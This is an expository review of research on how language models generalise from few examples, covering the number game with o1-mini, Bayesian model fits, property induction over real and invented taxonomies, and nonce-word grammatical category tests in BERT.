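An experimenter who gives a trained language model one example in a prompt should ask about each new case in a separate conversation. Otherwise, a model that had just accepted the number 8 would have two numbers to generalise from in the next question instead of one. The experimenter can compare the pattern of the model's answers with people's answers and with the predictions of fitted models.

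Bazigaran and Sohn did this with the number game and o1-mini. They took people's answers from a dataset that Bigelow and Piantadosi published in 2016. It contains 255 sets of one to four example numbers, drawn from 79 concepts that range from the even numbers to combinations such as 2ⁿ + 1. At least nine people said yes or no to each target number. Bazigaran and Sohn gave the model the same sets, with short instructions to answer yes or no directly. They asked about every target from 1 to 100 for each set and repeated the procedure ten times, for a total of 255,000 answers.

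After a single number, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number. People who saw only 10, 15 or 43 also accepted some nearby numbers and some that followed a rule, such as multiples of 5. People were not confident after one example, though. Ellis shows that those who have seen only 16 rate 64 as about 50 per cent likely to belong.

o1-mini generalised more like people when it was given more examples. Given 70 and 15, it found a rule that covers both numbers, as people did. When the examples were 10 and 3, people gradually became less likely to accept a number the further it was from the examples, but o1-mini's answers didn't show this gradual decline. Given three numbers, both people and o1-mini mainly followed rules.

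### Fitting models to the answers

Bazigaran and Sohn compared the patterns using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. Their baseline was a Bayesian model like Tenenbaum's, with half of the prior on rules and half on intervals. They altered this model in several ways to see which version came closest to each set of answers. The table gives the average divergence over example sets of all lengths. Lower numbers mean a better fit.

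| Version of the model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Best-fitting rule weight and noise level | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The best-fitting share of the prior for rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, which leaves nothing for intervals. A share of 1 can't explain o1-mini's answers on the one-number trials. In this model, a single number counts as an interval of length one, so giving rules the whole prior excludes the hypothesis under which a learner accepts only 43. The fitted share must mainly reflect the trials with several numbers, where o1-mini followed rules and its answers depended little on nearness.

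The version that came closest to o1-mini ignores the prior and picks the set with the highest likelihood, which is always the smallest set that fits. After one number, that set contains only the number itself. After a second, different number, that set no longer fits, and the smallest one that does is often a rule. For 2, 8 and 64, the set of powers of two has six members, while the shortest interval containing all three numbers has 63. This version therefore doesn't generalise from a single example but does from several, much as o1-mini did.

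We can work out how much the prior normally does to prevent this. Tenenbaum's list had 33 rules and 5,050 intervals. If the two groups share the prior equally, each rule starts at 0.5/33, or about 0.015, and each interval at 0.5/5,050, or about 0.0001. After the example 16, multiplying by the likelihoods gives

powers of two: 0.015 × 1/6 ≈ 0.0025

16 alone: 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001

The powers of two are about 25 times as probable. Without the prior, "16 alone" is ahead by six to one.

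But a learner without a prior still generalises beyond the example if it averages over hypotheses. If all 5,083 hypotheses start out equally likely, "16 alone" gets only about 2 per cent of the posterior, because more than a thousand intervals also contain 16 and together outweigh it. To stay with the example, the learner must also pick the single best hypothesis, or else start with a strong preference for sets of one number. Bazigaran and Sohn favour the first explanation and suggest that o1-mini may not consider several hypotheses at once. The two explanations can't be told apart from the one-number trials, which measure only the product of prior and likelihood. Even the best version is further from o1-mini (0.42) than the baseline is from people (0.36).

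The fits also bear on whether a language model follows the size principle. Dropping the principle from the fitted model made little difference for people but produced the worst fit of all for o1-mini. This could mean o1-mini treats the examples as random draws from the set. However, without the size principle, the fitted model gives more weight to large sets and so accepts more numbers, which makes it a poor fit for any learner that often answers no.

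The Bayesian baseline describes people only roughly. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) tested such a model on 51 sets from the same dataset. Its predictions correlated at 0.66 with people's acceptance rates, which is an R² of about 0.44, whereas Tenenbaum reported an R² of 0.91 for his eight participants. Fitting a separate prior for every hypothesis raised the correlation only to 0.67. A neural network that first learned to imitate the Bayesian model and was then trained on people's answers to other sets reached 0.81. For the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 0.53, but people largely miss that rule. A language model can therefore differ from the baseline without differing from people. o1-mini differed from both, as Bazigaran and Sohn also found that its answers were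 further from people's than the baseline's were.

### Why a model might answer no

o1-mini may have taken the question literally and treated the examples as the whole concept, in which case neither 17 nor 64 belongs with 16. But when it was given several numbers, it accepted others that were not among the examples, which counts against the simplest form of this explanation. The model may still treat a single number as a complete description and a list of three as a sample.

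Caution is harder to rule out. Suppose a learner follows the Bayesian formulas exactly but says yes only when the probability is above one half. In the six-hypothesis game from the first section, after the example 16, the probability is 0.23 for 64 and 0.07 for 17. The learner says no to both, although it considers 64 more than three times as likely. If the second example is 8, all the remaining hypotheses contain 64, so the learner says yes to 64. This learner has a good prior and averages over its hypotheses, yet it too fails to generalise from one example and succeeds with two.

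Asking a model ten times doesn't reveal its hidden preference if it gives the same answer every time. People's graded curves combine the answers of different people, who may draw the line in different places. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the variation in repeated answers across many psychology experiments. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72 per cent as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 per cent and Claude Opus's 10 per cent.

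In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) found what looks like caution of this kind. They described three objects with the same shape and colour, gave them an invented category name and asked whether a new object belonged if it matched the others only in shape or only in colour. They told the models that it was fine to be unsure and asked for a best guess, but Claude and GPT-4o rejected every such object. The same models did show preferences between shape and colour in another task, where they had to name an object that combined features of two categories. Their rejections in the yes-or-no task therefore don't show that they had no preference.

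Answers from the other models that Bazigaran and Sohn tried also suggest that a general tendency to say yes or no affects the results. DeepSeek-V3 mostly accepted only the example numbers, and GPT-4o-mini generalised to some extent. LLaMA-3-8B often accepted nearly every number, and for some sets it accepted none, so its answers are weak evidence about its number concepts. This pattern appeared at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer, and was less extreme at higher temperatures.

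Two changes to the procedure would help to distinguish caution from a missing prior. Researchers could record the probabilities that a model assigns to "yes" and "no" instead of only its answer. They could also ask whether 64 or 17 is more likely to belong. A learner that considers only the hypothesis "16 alone" has no reason to favour either number, but a cautious learner with the usual prior will choose 64.

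The fitting procedure also needs a check. One could simulate a cautious Bayesian learner and see which version of the model best fits its answers. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check for numerical functions. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models between 0 and 49 input-output pairs and asked for the next output. They then calculated how probable each answer was under several Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, to infer what sort of function the models expected. The answers were most probable under the process that generates the roughest functions. But when the researchers analysed the predictions of a learner built to expect smooth functions, it also appeared to expect rough ones.

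This happens because a process that assumes rough functions makes vaguer predictions, which penalise errors less. If an answer is off by 0.5, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives it a density of about 0.000015, while one with a standard deviation of 1 gives it 0.35. After Akata and colleagues corrected for this, smoother functions sometimes fitted the language models' answers best. The answers still fitted functions that vary over short distances better than functions that vary over long ones.

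### Newer models

Bazigaran and Sohn tested models from 2024. Wu and colleagues ran CogGym, a set of 258 experiments that includes the number game, on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The number-game trial they describe in detail gives the examples 15, 39 and 35 and asks whether 41 is likely to come next. Of the 11 participants, 18 per cent said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. Wu and colleagues conclude that people hedge between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties", while the models commit to the first compact rule that fits.

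Bayesian averaging complicates this conclusion. With Tenenbaum's 33 rules and 5,050 intervals sharing the prior equally, the probability that 41 belongs is about 0.88, because the odd numbers include 41 and so do most of the intervals that cover 15 to 39. A learner that hedges perfectly between rules and intervals would therefore also say yes, so the standard theory fails to predict people's reluctance. Perhaps people took "likely to come next" as a stricter test than "belongs to the set". The trial also isn't typical, because Wu and colleagues picked it for the disagreement between the models and people.

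No published study appears to report how a 2026 model answers after a single number, so it is unknown whether newer models still stay with the example.

Wu and colleagues found that models came closer to human data when asked to predict how a group of people would answer than when asked for their own answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median divergence on text experiments was 0.11 with predictions and 0.29 with repeated answers. But these predictions measure a model's knowledge of people. They could be accurate even if the model itself extended examples quite differently, so they can't replace a one-example probe.

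### Several examples that fit two rules

A prompt can contain many examples and still leave the rule open if all of them fit the same two rules. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) introduced AmbiBench, a set of tests that gives people and language models up to 20 examples to study how they settle on one of two possible tasks. It does not cover cases where the examples fit many, or even infinitely many, tasks.

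Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used 16 examples per prompt, eight for each of two labels that gave no hint of the intended task. In one case, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. The researchers then tested the model on positive restaurant reviews, which it would label 1 if it used sentiment and 0 if it used topic. For each pair of features, they ran 1,200 such tests and averaged the results over three random sets of examples.

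This design avoids the problem of caution, since either label commits the model to one of the two features. But it can't detect a third rule, because the scores for the two features always add up to 100 per cent. A model that labels texts by some other feature may score about 50 per cent on both and appear to have no preference.

Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002, the second of which had extra training to follow instructions. Both had a strong bias towards sentiment over features such as length, final punctuation or the presence of the word "food". On tasks with pairs of texts, like deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to rely on surface features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 relied on meaning. Instruction training may explain the difference, but the two models also had different pretraining data.

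The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature. Averaged over datasets and features, text-davinci-002 initially followed that feature in 30.5 per cent of tests. Adding examples that fitted only that feature raised the figure to 51.6 per cent, so the model still followed its original preference in almost half the tests despite those examples. Explaining the label after each example raised the figure to 64.3 per cent, while instructions and meaningful label words each raised it to about 55 per cent.

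### Simple concepts and "more than"

Prompts with many examples can also show which concepts a model learns most easily. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) taught models the made-up word "bnik" with 20 examples, ten labelled yes and ten labelled no. Each example gave the total number of objects and the number Alice had, and the label showed whether Alice had "bnik" of them. The researchers measured a concept's complexity by counting the operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" needs one operator, while "between 5 and 10" needs three because it combines two comparisons with "and". They discarded complex concepts that were nearly identical to simpler ones, so that a model couldn't score well by learning the simpler concept instead.

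Accuracy fell as complexity rose. Gemma-2-9B averaged 83 per cent on concepts with one operator and 66 per cent on those with five, and Qwen2-72B went from 90 to 74 per cent. Across the four models tested, the correlations between complexity and accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96. These correlations look stronger than they are because each is calculated from only five averages, one for each level of complexity. The results are consistent with a preference for simple concepts, but a model may instead have identified the right concept and then made mistakes in applying its longer formula. Wang and colleagues also used only one prompt template.

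Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, added a control for mistakes of this kind. The study compared "more than" with "less than", again with ten positive and ten negative examples per prompt. "More than half" is upward monotone, which means it stays true when the group it describes grows. For example, if more than half of the boxes are in Berlin, then more than half are in Germany. "Less than half" is downward monotone, so it stays true when the group shrinks. The prompt called the unknown concept "the desired quantity" in the main experiment and stated its meaning in the control. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the threshold is one half.

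| Model | "More than", learned | "Less than", learned | "More than", stated | "Less than", stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 77.2 | 41.8 | 84.2 | 77.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 90.6 | 44.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| K2-65B | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.2 | 92.8 |

In the control, where the meaning is stated, OLMo-2-32B applies "less than half" almost as well as "more than half", so most of its 46-point gap comes from learning the concept from examples. Difficulty applying the formula explains more of the gap for OLMo-2-13B, which still has a 7-point gap when the meaning is stated, but this is far smaller than its 35-point gap without it.

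Except when Alice has exactly half, the two concepts differ only in that yes and no are swapped. A learner that treated yes and no as arbitrary labels would do equally well on both concepts. Half of the test questions had the answer yes, so always giving the same answer would score 50 per cent. The two OLMo models scored below that on "less than half", so they sometimes answered as if having more objects called for a yes. This may be a bias about monotonicity, as Wang proposes, or a link between "yes" and large amounts. Testing other pairs of labels could separate these explanations, but Wang didn't do so.

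Wang suggests that "less than" is more complex because it contains a hidden negation, and cites experiments in which people take longer to check such statements. But in the vocabulary that Wang and colleagues used in 2024, "more than" and "less than" are both basic operators, so the two concepts are equally simple. The explanation works only in a vocabulary where "more than" is basic and "less than" is its negation. Goodman's example of "green" and "grue" raises the same problem, because we can't use a preference for simplicity to predict how a learner will generalise until we specify the language in which its concepts are simple.

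### The same object in a picture and in words

Allen and colleagues studied whether models generalise differently from an example when it is a picture than when it is a description. They photographed ten shapes in four colours and gave Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude either the pictures or short descriptions of the objects. In one task, the model was given one example from each of two categories, such as a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and had to name a yellow cube. Answering "dax" meant that it generalised by shape, and "fep" that it generalised by colour.

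All three models leaned further towards shape when they saw pictures than when they read descriptions, both in this task and in the yes-or-no task with three examples. But when the researchers showed three to six objects without category names and asked for the odd one out, Claude's preference for shape was stronger with text. GPT-4o leaned the same way, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

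The models also favoured shape more when a description put shape first, as in "shape cube and color red", than when it put colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a clue, since people often mention the most useful feature first. On that view, a description also tells a model which features someone chose to mention and in what order, whereas a photograph shows all the visible features at once.

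Gemini 1.5 was the only model given the yes-or-no task with a single object. Its answers in this and several related conditions tended to favour shape but were noisy and inconsistent. The clearer preferences in this study therefore come from tasks that showed the model at least two objects.

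## One fact about one thing: categories before, during and after pretraining

Property induction applies the one-example probe to familiar kinds of thing instead of numbers. The experimenter states one fact, for instance that robins have sesamoid bones, and asks whether sparrows or whales have them too. Most people know nothing about sesamoid bones, so they have to answer from what they know about the animals. Psychologists call such an unfamiliar property a blank predicate. Researchers testing language models often use a nonce word, an invented word such as "daxable", because the model has no stored meaning for it.

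In 1975 Lance Rips showed that people extend a fact from one animal to another according to how similar the animals are, rather than by logical entailment. Daniel Osherson and colleagues described 13 regularities in such judgements in 1990. Han, Ransom and colleagues tested eleven of them on people and two OpenAI models in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023). People extend a property from cats to lions more readily than from cats to giraffes, because lions are more similar to cats. They are also more willing to conclude that all birds have a property if they are told that robins have it than if they are told that penguins do, because robins are more typical birds. Direction can matter too. People often find the step from mice to bats more convincing than the reverse, probably because unusual animals are more likely to have unusual properties, but this effect is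 less reliable than those of similarity and typicality.

The Bayesian account from the first section can produce the asymmetry. If the weight of a set is its prior times its likelihood, then

P(bats have it | mice have it) = weight of sets with both / weight of sets with mice

P(mice have it | bats have it) = weight of sets with both / weight of sets with bats

The numerators are equal, so the step from mice to bats is stronger than the reverse only if the sets that contain bats but not mice, such as "bats alone" or "flying animals", outweigh the sets that contain mice but not bats.

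Osherson and colleagues explained the same effect through similarity. For a single fact about a, their similarity-coverage model gives

strength(a → b) = α × sim(a, b) + (1 − α) × average of sim(a, c) over all c in the category

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and the average, called coverage, measures how typical a is. For example, suppose an invented category contains only a mouse, a bat and a dog. The similarities are 0.4 for mouse and bat, 0.6 for mouse and dog, and 0.2 for bat and dog, and each animal has a similarity of 1 to itself. The coverage is then 0.67 for the mouse and 0.53 for the bat. With α = 0.5, the strength is 0.53 from mouse to bat and 0.47 from bat to mouse. This formula requires a category to average over, but Steven Sloman proposed an account in 1993 that only compares features and stores no categories. A language model that reproduces the human pattern might therefore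 be using a taxonomy, similarity or both.

### Scoring a language model

An experimenter can put a premise such as "Robins can dax" before a conclusion and measure how much it raises the probability a language model assigns to the conclusion, instead of asking the model for a yes or no. The table shows invented probabilities for the words "can dax" after three nouns.

| Start of the conclusion | Without the premise | After "Robins can dax" | Increase |
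|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | 0.0001 | 0.020 | 200-fold |
| Whales | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 100-fold |
| Teapots | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 80-fold |

After the premise, the model gives "can dax" a higher probability after "Whales" than after "Sparrows", but it already did so before it had read anything about robins, and the premise helps sparrows twice as much as whales. In this example, teapots gain almost as much as whales, which shows that most of the increase comes from repetition, since language models tend to reuse words that have just appeared.

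Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, avoided the need for a baseline by keeping the conclusion fixed. They measured the probability of "All birds can dax" after a single premise, such as "Robins can dax" or "Penguins can dax". They tested GPT, GPT-2, BERT and other models of that generation on 12,180 pairs of premise and conclusion covering ten categories.

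Misra and colleagues also measured two possible sources of error. To estimate the effect of repetition, they replaced the category in the conclusion, as in "All fruits can dax". They also shuffled the words of the premise to test whether individual words were enough to affect the scores. A shuffled premise still contains "robins", which might make "birds" more likely even if the model doesn't connect robins with daxing. Together, the two controls accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the scores, mostly through repetition. After they removed these effects, the scores correlated with people's typicality ratings at between 0.27 and 0.45. The number of parameters made almost no difference.

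### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people

Han and colleagues asked people and models which of two arguments was stronger, using 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. Arguments testing typicality or asymmetry had one premise each, but those testing similarity had two, such as one about robins and one about bluejays.

GPT-4 showed the effects of similarity and typicality in all three domains, as people did. It showed no reliable asymmetry in any domain, but people showed it clearly only for birds, so this is a small difference. With only 24 pairs for each effect in each domain, the test could also have missed a weak preference. GPT-4's results come from the best of four prompts, so they may overstate how well it does with an arbitrary wording.

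GPT-3.5 showed none of these effects, although the same researchers had found similarity and typicality effects in a 2022 evaluation. In that evaluation they presented every pair in both orders, which cancels any preference for the first or second argument. They concluded that argument order and other superficial features of the prompt strongly affected GPT-3.5.

In a second experiment, people and models rated single arguments from 0 to 100. When the conclusion was about another specific kind, such as from canaries to storks, GPT-4's ratings predicted people's nearly as well as the similarity-coverage model, which used similarity ratings from people. But GPT-4's ratings of single-premise arguments about all mammals were uncorrelated with people's, and GPT-3.5 did better on these. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made GPT-4 reluctant to go beyond the stated facts.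 A chat version of GPT-3.5 with such training gave noncommittal answers to almost a quarter of the arguments about whole categories. Because of this caution, the ratings may not show what categories a model has, and the same may be true of tests of number concepts in o1-mini.

### An invented taxonomy

These studies can't show where a model's categories came from, because nobody knows how often each animal appeared in the training text or what the text said about it. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by inventing the entities, their properties and the taxonomy. They then continued pretraining models from Pythia and OLMo 2, two families with public checkpoints, and added sentences about these entities to each model's original training text. Training was otherwise unchanged. The models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

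The taxonomy was a tree of eight entities, divided into two groups of four, each of which was divided into two pairs. Every group at every level, including the whole tree, had two properties that all its members shared. The training text only stated which entity had which property, in sentences like "hodger gruffres branely". It never named a group or stated which entities belonged together, so a model could discover the groups only from the shared properties.

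One entity also had a probe property that no other entity had in the training text. The researchers tested whether the model extended this property to the entity's sibling, called the target. For comparison, each of the six entities outside the pair had its own control property.

| Entities | Properties shared with the target | Property of their own |
|---|---|---|
| The target's sibling | 6 | the probe property |
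| The other two in the group of four | 4 | a control property each |
| The four in the other half of the tree | 2 | a control property each |

The properties were two-word phrases, a verb and an adverb. The researchers gave the model the target's name and the verb, then compared the probabilities of the adverbs that completed the probe and control properties. The adverbs had the same number of tokens, so none had an advantage from being shorter. The induction advantage is the difference

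log p(probe property | target) − average of log p(control property | target)

averaged over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which did not occur in training. If the probe property had a probability of 0.20 and every control property 0.05, the advantage would be ln 4, or about 1.39.

The probe was a single fact, repeated thousands of times during training. For 5,000 training steps, four of the 32 passages in every batch came from the invented taxonomy, and one of the four stated the probe and control facts. The models also learned 48 shared facts, six for each of the eight entities. The sentences varied in wording, and Sobotka and colleagues ran the main experiments with three different sets of invented words. In preliminary trials with fewer repetitions, the models failed to learn even the facts in the training text.

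In Pythia (160 million parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion), the probe property became more probable for the target than the control properties did. It was still most probable for the entity that had it in training. The models therefore recalled the fact and extended it, more strongly within the pair than across the tree.

When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference between the probe and control properties disappeared. The text still contained the probe fact but no longer indicated which entities were alike. The grouping the model had used to extend the probe fact must therefore have come from the other 48 facts. The experiment is also a useful check on the one-example probe, because the researchers knew which categories the model could have learned, and the probe detected them.

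### When the distinctions appear

Sobotka and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for each entity. Two entities' vectors became more similar the more levels of the tree the entities shared. A clustering procedure that repeatedly joins everything into pairs reproduced the whole taxonomy from OLMo 2's vectors and nearly all of it from Pythia's. It failed to do so before the models were given the invented sentences. The procedure always produces a balanced tree, so it tests only which entities go together, not whether a tree is the right shape. Eight entities can form 315 such trees, so a random match with the true one is unlikely.

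A theory of simple linear networks by Andrew Saxe and colleagues (2019) predicts that they learn coarse distinctions before fine ones, as children do. For example, they would learn to tell animals from plants before dogs from cats. The final order of the similarities fits this theory but doesn't show which distinction the model learned first. The induction advantage can't show this either, because it averages the control properties of close and distant entities. Scoring each row of the table separately would show whether a model distinguishes the two halves of the tree before it distinguishes the pairs.

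The researchers introduced the invented sentences at different checkpoints, from networks with no pretraining to fully pretrained models, and kept the learning rate constant. With some exceptions, the induction advantage was larger at later checkpoints. The earlier pretraining text contained none of the invented entities, so it cannot have taught the model these categories, but it seems to have made the model better at using shared properties to form new categories.

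When the invented sentences stopped after 5,000 steps and ordinary training continued, the models' recall of the facts and their induction advantage both declined within a few hundred steps. A probe of a finished model may therefore miss a category that the model had earlier in pretraining.

### Why larger models generalised less

With the same invented text, larger models had a smaller induction advantage. Pythia's smallest model (70 million parameters) generalised more strongly along the taxonomy than its 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did so more strongly than the 7-billion-parameter version.

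Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly store each fact separately, while a small one has to save space by grouping entities that share properties. The larger Pythia models did learn the trained facts faster and had a smaller advantage during the first 1,000 steps. In terms of the number game, they behave as if they gave more weight to the hypothesis that only the trained entity has the property.

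This explanation is plausible but not established. Each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, so the models may have differed in more than size. They also all trained on the same amount of invented text, although developers normally train larger models on more data. A large model might form the same categories if it saw more of the text. The result therefore does not show that large models in general have weaker categories. GPT-4 reproduced more of the human pattern than GPT-3.5 did.

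The absolute size of the advantage also depends on the training set-up. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Pythia's original batch size of 1,024 passages, the invented sentences made up only about 0.1 per cent of the text. For the target, the model still gave the probe property a higher probability than the control properties, but the gap grew more slowly.

### When the prompt and the weights disagree

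In the experiments so far, the model learned the categories and the probe fact together. Sobotka and colleagues also separated them, which brings the design closer to an ordinary one-example probe. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia and OLMo 2 models on the shared properties alone, then stated the probe and control properties in the prompt. The models extended the probe property to the target more than they extended the control properties, which shows that they could apply categories in their weights to a property that appeared only in the prompt. This required several repetitions of a list of seven facts, one about the probe property and six about the controls. The researchers used the larger Pythia model because the 160-million-parameter one could not reliably copy a property from the prompt, even for the same entity.

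Sobotka and colleagues then tested prompts that conflicted with the model's training. Its weights favoured extending a property from one entity to a second, but the facts in the prompt grouped the first entity with a third. As the prompt repeated these facts, the model came to extend the property more to the third entity than to the second. Extra examples had less effect on Si and colleagues' GPT-3 model, but its preferences came from ordinary language, whereas Sobotka and colleagues had only recently trained their models on eight invented entities. Their result therefore doesn't show how easily a prompt could get a model to group robins with whales.

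Retraining the weights on a conflicting taxonomy was less successful. The models gradually lost the old grouping but learned the new one less well than models never trained on the old one. So a prompt can change how a model generalises without removing the earlier grouping from its weights.

### Which texts teach a category

The sentences in *Latent Taxonomies* are much more regular than ordinary text, which contains exceptions and conditions as well as plain statements. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) examined how these kinds of text relate to what models learn about categories. It tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion on 199 category-feature pairs, such as aeroplanes and "fast". The test measures whether a model adjusts what it knows about a category to different members, but it is not a one-example probe because it doesn't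 introduce a new property.

A model should treat red aeroplanes as about as fast as aeroplanes in general, those with strong engines as faster, and those with broken engines as slower. Mun and colleagues compared the probability of "fast" after each phrase with that of the most likely next word. The smallest Pythia model handled irrelevant details such as colour correctly in 71.4 per cent of cases, and the best models did so in 95.5 per cent. But the share of cases in which a helpful detail made the feature more likely fell from 81.9 per cent to about half. Accuracy on comparisons between irrelevant and weakening details stayed near chance at every model size.

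The researchers then sampled up to 4,000 passages per pair from the models' training text. They measured how often the category and feature appeared in the same document, relative to chance, and used another language model to sort the passages by type. Strong co-occurrence was associated with better results only in the larger Pythia models and in OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters. Results also tended to be better for pairs with more passages that gave a reason for the feature, such as an oven staying hot because the cooks kept adding charcoal, and worse for pairs with more passages that just repeated the rule.

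These relationships were weak. The largest correlation was 0.21, and only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests: co-occurrence in Pythia with 12 billion parameters (0.13) and reason-giving passages in OLMo 3 with 32 billion (0.16). Each accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between pairs.

A controlled experiment gave clearer evidence that repeating a fact is not enough to teach a model when it applies. Mun and colleagues trained models with 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories and added stories about two invented categories, including "pezzdens", which were fast. When the added stories only repeated the rule, the model kept the feature despite irrelevant details in 90 per cent of checks, but raised its probability in only 3 per cent of checks where a detail made the feature more likely. When the stories linked the feature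 to a context, these figures were 35 and 62 per cent. Training on a mixture of all the story types worked best overall, but the model still passed only 51 per cent of the comparisons.

### Taxonomy, similarity or co-occurrence

*Latent Taxonomies* largely rules out the possibility that a model extends a property from one sibling to another simply because their names often appear together, as "robin" and "sparrow" might. Each passage about shared properties covered all the entities at one level of the tree, so siblings did not appear in the same passages more often than other entities. The target was also absent from the passages that stated the probe and control properties. Its sibling differed from the other entities in that its name occurred with the same properties as the target's.

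But the design cannot distinguish a stored taxonomy from graded similarity. Siblings share six properties and more distant entities share four or two, so entities closer in the tree always share more properties. A model that stored no tree and extended a property to other entities in proportion to the number of properties they shared would produce the same order. The clustering result doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because vectors that reflect the number of shared properties would form the same tree.

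Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated taxonomy from similarity using real words. They told a model that a category, such as birds, was daxable and asked whether something else was daxable. Half of the 4,032 pairs joined a category to one of its members and half to something outside it, and both halves included similar and dissimilar items. By one of their measures, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82). A model that relies on taxonomy should extend the property to penguins, while one that relies only on this measure of similarity should favour bees.

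The four models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, used both taxonomy and similarity. Their answers matched the taxonomy in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance. They favoured yes more strongly when the item was similar to the category, whether or not it was a member. On average they mostly still favoured yes for dissimilar members, so similarity adjusted the answer but did not replace membership as its basis. Rodriguez and colleagues also traced the behaviour to parts of the models' internal activity and found taxonomy and similarity entangled there.

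The strength of the similarity effect is harder to determine. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure derived from people's odd-one-out choices, but only at 0.26 to 0.42 with one derived from text. But for the first measure, the researchers represented a category such as "bird" by the average of its members, which builds some of the taxonomy into the similarity score. Comparing similar and dissimilar items separately for members and non-members is therefore more informative than the overall correlation. The researchers also tested generalisation from a category to its members, rather than from one member to another. If "birds are daxable" means that all birds are, it follows logically that penguins are, whereas robins being daxable doesn't imply that sparrows are.

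Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) asked in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* whether a model applies a rule such as "if it is a crow, it is a bird" to pictures. They connected a Qwen3 language model to an image network that had never trained on text. They trained only the connection, using thousands of photographs with specific labels such as "crow". Even when this training included no pictures labelled "bird" or with any other general category, the system identified these categories in new pictures better than chance. With a randomly initialised language model it stayed close to chance, so the knowledge came from pretraining on text.

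The researchers then swapped labels within a category, so that pictures of penguins were labelled "crow", and the system recognised birds about as well as before. When they swapped labels across categories, so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, its accuracy fell to chance. A rule that connects only the words would work equally well in both cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that the generalisation also depends on the members of a category looking alike.

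This does not prove that the language model has no such rule. During training, the connection had to make the model answer yes to "Is there a crow in this image?" when given a picture of a kayak. It could have done this without turning the picture into anything that the model treats like the word "crow", and then the rule would not apply.

An invented taxonomy could test this more directly if the entity most similar to the target were not the closest one in the tree. Suppose the target and one distant entity shared six more properties that no other entity had. They would then have eight properties in common, while the target and its sibling would have six. A model that counts shared properties should generalise a new property to the target more strongly from the distant entity, whereas a model that relies on the original tree should still do so more strongly from the sibling. The extra properties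 might also lead the model to form a different tree, so the researchers would have to test whether it still grouped the other entities in the same way.

Changing the kind of property would test both explanations. Misra (2021) notes in his thesis proposal, *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, that people may extend a biological property from robins to swans but a behavioural one from hawks to tigers. A single tree or similarity score can't produce both patterns, because the distance between two animals would be the same for every property. A nonce property like "daxable" hides this difference, because the word doesn't indicate whether the property concerns bones or hunting. An experimenter could add that information to the prompt and see whether the model groups the same animals differently.

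## A new word met once: grammar and object kinds

In property induction, a new word such as "daxable" describes a familiar thing. Researchers can also give a model a new word for the thing itself and test where else the model predicts it. Someone who has read only "the blick" will accept "I went to a blick" and reject "I blick with some friends". The first two phrases share only the new word, so the reader can't be relying on past experience of "blick". "The blick" must be enough for the reader to place the word in a category, here nouns, whose members also fit the gap in "I went to a ___". Barbara Höhle and colleagues used this logic with infants in 2004. They played new words in short contexts, then used head turns to measure whether the infants distinguished correct from incorrect uses in new sentences.

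### Two new words, one sentence each

Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, adapted the infant experiment for BERT-large, a model that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. BERT's vocabulary includes 1,000 reserved tokens that never occur in its training text, so their embeddings (the vectors that represent them at the network's input) are still random. The researchers used two of these tokens as new words, each in a single sentence. To compare nouns with verbs, they used "A w1 needs two people" and "She w2 at the group", where w1 and w2 are the new words. Both sentences had the same number of words, with the new word in the same position, so BERT could not use length or position to distinguish the noun from the verb.

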